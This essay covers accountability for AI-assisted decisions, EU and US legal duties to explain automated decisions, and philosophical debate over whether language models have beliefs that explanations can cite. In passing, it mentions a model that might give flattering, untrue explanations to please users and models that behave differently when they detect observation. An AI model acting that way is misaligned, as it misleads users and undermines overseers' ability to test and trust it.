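1. When a decision made with AI wrongs someone, there should be a person who can answer for it. Among other things, this encourages people to decide carefully.
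2. Developers often can't foresee a system's biases, so the responsible person usually has to be someone who sees the recommendation and makes the final choice.
3. People are responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Someone who switches on a light and electrocutes a neighbour, through a fault that nobody could have foreseen, is not to blame for the death.
4. Without the software's reasons, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her.
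5. So he can't be responsible for the discrimination unless he has access to those reasons.

The problem is worst when Herbert and the software disagree. Suppose he puts April among the top three candidates and the software doesn't. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, his choice is arbitrary. If he can see the software's reasons, he can check whether it has a fact wrong, such as her work experience, or weighs a fact in a way he disagrees with. Reasons can help even when the software uses proxies. If it relied on April's university, hobbies and postcode, Herbert might realise what these have in common and compare her with similar candidates.

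Baum and colleagues think a counterfactual would help Herbert less. In one version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the counterfactual explanation is that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Herbert can't tell from this whether the software counted the bribe against the value of her degree, against her character, or both. He might agree with one of these judgments and not the other.

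They overstate their case when they say that a recommendation is pointless if it agrees with what the manager already thinks, because independent agreement can justify more confidence. They also accept reasons taken from a simplified model of the software, provided the model behaves enough like the software. If the reason taken from that model were "too little experience" when the software had relied on a proxy for race, Herbert would feel reassured but be no closer to knowing what he was doing.

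Baum and colleagues use a system's "reason" to mean any information that influenced its recommendation, whether or not the system is aware of it. Herbert therefore needs to know which facts influenced the recommendation, in which direction and how strongly. He could learn this either from a scientific description of the software or from one that describes it as having beliefs.

### What the law asks for

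The main legal duties to explain automated decisions in the EU and the United States require an account of which information affected the decision and, to varying degrees, how. They don't require the vocabulary of either folk psychology or scientific models.

In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, better known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, a mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria when it refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month.

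The CJEU ruled that under the GDPR the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. A formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because the information must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a counterfactual might be sufficient, with the company saying how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a procedure behind closed doors. The GDPR doesn't cover bail, because a separate EU directive governs personal data in criminal justice.

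Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision. It covers decisions that seriously affect a person and rely on most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those for credit scoring, hiring and some uses in criminal justice. The person can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This is closer to a reason explanation of the whole decision than to an account of the software, and Herbert would have to include his own part in it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so anyone who wants to rely on the article would need to check the current transitional provisions.

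In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must name a factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, but doesn't have to explain how or why it counted against them. For instance, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

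This is a feature attribution cut down to its largest items, and it is less informative than what the CJEU requires. The commentary also lets the lender choose the baseline, so the lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either people who only just qualified or the average for all applicants. For the applicant with three missed payments, the first comparison could put the missed payments at the top of the notice and the second his income. Both notices would be lawful, but the first might lead him to pay his bills on time and the second to look for a better-paid job.

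## Whether machines have beliefs and goals that an explanation can cite

A lender can cite missed payments in a refusal letter without deciding whether its software believes anything. An assistant that tells the consultant "I booked the 7:10 because I believed the 8:00 would be late" makes a stronger claim. The delay record must have influenced the booking, which a tester can check by changing the record and seeing whether the booking changes. The assistant must also have something that counts as a belief, and philosophers disagree about what that requires.

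### What would make "believed" true

Interpretationists, such as Dennett and Davidson, judge whether a system has beliefs and desires only by its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) write in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on this view, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain the complex ways it behaves. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals.

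One booking shows very little about what the assistant believes, because a belief explains a choice only in combination with a desire. Someone who wants to be on time and distrusts the 8:00 would take the 7:10, but so would someone who wants a quiet carriage and thinks the early train is emptier. An interpretationist would want to see what the assistant does when the 8:00 becomes punctual or the 7:10 becomes crowded. On this view, if distrust of the 8:00 keeps predicting the assistant's choices, then the assistant distrusts the 8:00, whatever is going on in its circuits. Shevlin (2026) explains in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that Dennett considered beliefs more than mere conveniences, because talk of beliefs picks out real patterns in behaviour that we would otherwise miss.

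Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, also consider a system's internal states. For them, the assistant believes that the 8:00 will be late only if it has an internal state that means this and functions as a belief, for instance by helping to produce the booking. If a programmer had put the 8:00 on a list of trains never to book, the software would avoid that train just as a distrustful traveller would, but nothing in it would represent lateness. Fodor also required that a thinker be able to recombine the parts of its thoughts, so that a system able to think that the 8:00 is slower than the 7:10 could also think the reverse.

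Fictionalists regard the sentence "The assistant believed that the 8:00 would be late" as useful but not literally true. They think it is true only within a story we tell about the software, just as Donald Duck is angry only within his film. Even within that story, it would be wrong to say that the assistant believed the 8:00 was too expensive if price played no part in the booking.

### How far language models qualify

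Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. They take five conditions for representation from competing theories. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They think language models meet all five, with training taking the place of natural selection.

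One of their examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a small program whose only input is the model's internal activity, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time. The model played equally well after an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training, so it hadn't just memorised games.

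Some sceptics object that a system trained to predict words has no reason to represent anything else. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict words, since working out some physics makes it easier to continue a physics textbook. Others doubt that text alone can connect a system to the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a brilliant octopus that listens in on a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When an islander describes a catapult she has invented, they argue, the octopus can't know what she means. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus but point out that a clever enough listener could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

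They find the evidence inconclusive on the further requirement that beliefs and desires guide action, though some of it is favourable. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had earlier been the player who responds to offers. Newer systems that write software break a task into parts, run tests and change the plan when something fails, and it is natural to describe them as having beliefs about the code and intentions about what to do next.

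On the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein list four difficulties:

- The user's prompt sets the agent's goal.
- An agent typically starts each session with no memory of earlier ones.
- Training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, and these may form a patchwork rather than a coherent set of desires.
- A slight change in the wording of a request can change what the model does.

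The first two matter less for explaining a single booking. A human secretary also books trains because someone asked her to, and she still wants to get the booking right. A belief only has to last as long as the decision it explains, and some systems now keep memories between conversations.

Instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat, makes even a single booking hard to explain. If the assistant books the 7:10 when the consultant writes "book me a train" and the 8:00 when she adds "please", a belief about delays can't explain the difference. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied behaviour, with the model sometimes saying things it doesn't believe. The second reply would preserve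 the claim that the model has beliefs but make its explanations unreliable, because it might say "I believed the 8:00 would be late" just to please the user.

### Reading beliefs off the internals

If representationalists are right, researchers should be able to look for a model's beliefs directly. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls this project propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the 8:00 will be late". A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 30%.

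To cite a system's beliefs or goals, an explanation needs to identify both the proposition the system represents and whether the system believes it or has it as a goal. Finding the concepts in a network doesn't identify the proposition, because "kill" and "humans" are both active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The distinction between belief and goal matters because a lending model that believes a certain group is often refused loans is very different from one that has this as a goal.

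Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. His illustration is a chess program whose log contains the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller version would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. For the train, part of a log might read:

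- Goal: the consultant arrives by 10:00.
- Judgment (probability 0.3): the 8:00 will be at least 20 minutes late.
- Goal: book the 7:10.

This log would show that "I believed the 8:00 would be late" is false on any view of machine belief, because the assistant thought the train would probably be on time. It should have said that it estimated a 30% chance of a long delay.

Nobody can produce such a log yet. Chalmers reviews four current methods and finds that each supplies only part of what it would need.

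| Method | What it can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Finds where a model stores a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | It handles one fact at a time, and the results are fragile |
| Probes | Read off whether the model treats a given statement as true | Someone has to choose the statements and know the right answers, and goals are out of reach so far |
| Sparse autoencoders | Turn the model's activity into a list of features, with no need to choose them in advance | Most features correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and not to whole propositions |
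| Written reasoning | Gives whole sentences, sometimes including goals and probabilities | It is often unfaithful and leaves things out |

Work on causal tracing shows how fragile a model's apparent beliefs can be. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when they gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who really believed that the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions.

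Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that researchers are wrong to start from internal states. Researchers typically find a promising state and check it against a list of features that beliefs should have, such as being mostly true, fitting together and guiding behaviour. States that aren't beliefs can pass the same checks. For example, a probe trained to detect truth may have learned to detect what experts widely believe, because the two nearly always coincide in its training data. One well-known truth probe failed on negated sentences, although later probes have done better.

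Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for practical purposes. Acceptance changes with the stakes, whereas belief should change only with the evidence. An assistant that sees a 30% chance of delay might plan as if the 8:00 will be late when the consultant has a job interview, but not when she is meeting a friend for coffee. The accurate explanation would then be "I planned as if it would be late," not "I believed it would be late." A probe applied to one booking can't distinguish belief from acceptance, but a tester can do so by changing the importance of the meeting while keeping the delay record the same, and then changing the record while keeping the meeting the same.

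Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by observing behaviour across many settings, varying the prompts, the available tools, the conversation so far and the model's training or standing instructions. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover that birds fly by studying a single ostrich feather. They think observed behaviour has to supply the hypotheses that researchers then test inside the network. They don't reject studying internals or attributing beliefs to models.

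The disagreement with Chalmers is smaller than it looks, because he also wants evidence about how a system uses its internal states. For example, when researchers altered the Othello model's activity so that it represented a black piece as white, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Friedman and Duede acknowledge a weakness of behavioural tests, which is that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching. For a company that wants to know what its assistant may say, varying the record and the stakes is still the easier place to start, and it is the only option if the company can't access the model's internals.

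### Mindless machine, role-player or minimal agent

Shevlin starts from everyday practice and asks both whether language models have mental states and whether users should talk as if they do. He compares three frameworks.

| Framework | Does the model have mental states? | May users talk as if it does? |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless machines | No | No |
| Mere role-players | No | Yes, as they do with fiction |
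| Minimal cognitive agents | Perhaps beliefs, desires and intentions, to a degree | Yes, for those |

People who consider models mindless often argue that models "just" predict the next word. Shevlin answers that describing a system at one level doesn't rule out describing it at another. We can also describe people as networks of firing neurons, and they still have beliefs.

Shevlin thinks the argument does contain a useful lesson, which is that some mental concepts depend on how a thing works inside. People with aphantasia, who report little or no mental imagery, can still solve puzzles about rotated objects, and we say that they do so without imagery, not that they use a different kind of imagery. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep" and includes pain, nausea and emotion among them. He calls belief and desire "shallow" because we attribute them mainly from patterns of behaviour. It may therefore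 be acceptable for an assistant to say that it expected a delay, but not that it was anxious about one.

The role-player framework adapts a proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who suggest treating a chatbot as playing a character. It suits the stranger things that models say about themselves. For example, when Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine business in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". The framework explains ordinary competence less well. We can predict what a character in a play will do because a real author or actor has real intentions. If nobody behind the assistant's character believes anything, our ability to predict the character so well is puzzling. One possible answer is that the model stitches together patterns from human writing. Shevlin finds this more convincing for early models, which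 drifted between voices, than for assistants that search the web, take in new information and pursue a task.

He is therefore drawn to the idea of minimal agents, whose beliefs can resemble ours in some respects and not in others. Human beliefs vary too. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a relative, yet they don't work out what else would follow. States can differ in how much they respond to evidence, connect to other thoughts and involve emotion. By these measures, a language model that can discuss the 8:00's delays, plan around them and revise its estimate has states noticeably more like human beliefs than a chess computer does, since the chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game. A fixed formula that subtracts points for past delays is closer to the chess computer. Two booking assistants could therefore give the consultant the same ticket,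 even though the word "believed" fits only one of them well.

Shevlin sets aside consciousness and the question of what gives mental states their content, and he admits that someone with strict requirements for either may find his case incomplete. He also warns against relying on models' statements about themselves, since they would have learned to produce "I believe" from human writing whether or not they had beliefs.

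### Acting for a reason

Even a machine with beliefs might not act on them in the way "because" suggests. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes, much as Malle does, between the reasons why something behaves as it does and the reasons for which it acts. Oversleeping may explain why someone missed a lecture, but they act on it only if, say, they see a doctor about it. A robot's programming and surroundings are reasons why it behaves as it does. Sandis asks whether a robot can also act on considerations that it takes to favour what it does.

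The delay record could be a reason of either kind for the booking. If the software only subtracts five points, it is hard to say that it treated the record as a reason. The case is stronger for an assistant that weighs the risk of delay against fifty minutes of sleep, and changes its mind when the consultant says the meeting can start without her. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats acting for reasons as one of several dimensions of agency, alongside others such as goal-directedness and long-term planning, which would allow the answer to be a matter of degree.

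A reason also has to be a reason for something in particular. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, who is refused a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, and she points to a number in the middle, 13,483, and asks what it has to do with her. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. Lucie wants to know what makes even the final number an assessment of her creditworthiness, since the same program could have rated people's political views if it had been trained on different data.

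Cappelen and Dever argue that this question comes before any request for reasons. If the score of 550 that SmartCredit, a credit-scoring system, gives Lucie doesn't mean that she is a high risk, there is no such claim to justify. In their view, what the output means depends on outside factors, such as the system's history, and can't be found by inspecting the calculations. That meaning affects which reasons are relevant. SmartCredit learned by imitating scores that human assessors had given to past applicants. If 550 means that Lucie is unlikely to repay, the bank owes her evidence about repayment. If it means only that assessors would have given her a low score, the bank owes her an explanation of why they gave low scores, and she can ask whether they were right.

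They also suggest that internal computations may be irrelevant to explanation, since people have always explained their actions without knowing anything about their brains. That goes too far, because people have also often been wrong about why they acted, as the shoppers were about the stockings. Outside factors may determine that a state means "the 8:00 is unreliable", but they can't determine whether that state produced the booking. Finding that out requires running the system with the state or its inputs changed.

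### What an honest explanation may say

A company can't wait for philosophers to agree before its assistant answers the consultant. It can work out what each view would permit.

| View | What the company should establish first | What the assistant may then say |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | That distrust of the 8:00 predicts its bookings across many different trips | "I thought the 8:00 might be late." |
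| Representationalism | That an internal state with this meaning helped to produce the booking | The same sentence |
| Fictionalism | That the story leads listeners to correct predictions | "You could say I didn't trust the 8:00." |

A sentence like "the 8:00's record of delays led me to book the 7:10" is acceptable on every view if a test has shown that the record made the difference. Chalmers also suggests less loaded words for the attitudes themselves. Even a thermostat has a goal in some sense, and a program that calculates a probability can report an "estimate" without anyone having to decide whether it has a mind.

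When a single fact decided what a system did, an explanation can cite that fact and lose little by not mentioning beliefs. Mentioning a belief is more useful when a system has worked for hours on a large program and someone asks why it rewrote a particular file. "It thought the fault was in the date format" sums up dozens of steps and lets a colleague predict where the system will look next. A list of the inputs that influenced each step would be accurate but much harder to use.

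### Mental words with a caveat

One compromise is to keep the mental words and add that they aren't literal, as in "I thought the 8:00 might be late, though I don't have thoughts the way you do."

The caveat shouldn't make predictions less reliable. The consultant can infer that the assistant would book the 8:00 if that train became punctual, equally well whether the "thought" is real or a manner of speaking. But a caveat about accuracy, such as "I may be wrong about why I chose it", gives her a reason to doubt the prediction. If a company confuses the two by having its assistant say "I'm only an AI and don't really have reasons", she could ignore an explanation that the company's own tests had confirmed.

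It is less certain whether users take in the caveat. Researchers who study robots often say that people can attribute mental states to a machine without committing themselves to the reality of those states. People can plainly say that a robot wants something, or assume it just to predict the robot's behaviour, without believing it. But if attributing a desire means believing that the machine has it, nobody can attribute one and remain uncommitted. A caveat can therefore tell the consultant what the company means by "thought" without determining what she comes to believe.

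Shevlin doubts that a detached attitude will last. Readers of a novel can easily remember that the characters aren't real, but the makers of companion chatbots use first-person pronouns and emotional language to make the chatbots seem real, so users would have to keep suppressing their ordinary social reactions. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it applies less to a program that books trains. He does cite a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. But Chen and colleagues found that people gave language models low ratings for "holding beliefs" even after watching a video that presented them as companions, so many users may not need to be reminded that a chatbot's "beliefs" aren't literal.

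None of this shows what effect a caveat has when added to an explanation. A direct test would add a third version, with mental verbs and a caveat, to the long-term comparison of explanations with and without mental verbs. If the caveat worked, people who saw it would predict the assistant's bookings as well as people who saw mental verbs alone, and would be no more inclined to say that the assistant has beliefs than people who saw neither.

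Until someone runs such a test, it seems better to state the caveat once, when a traveller first uses the assistant, because people will probably stop reading it if it appears in every answer. Short answers hardly need it, since the assistant can give them without claiming anything about a mind. For example, "The 8:00 is often late, so I booked the 7:10" supports the same prediction.
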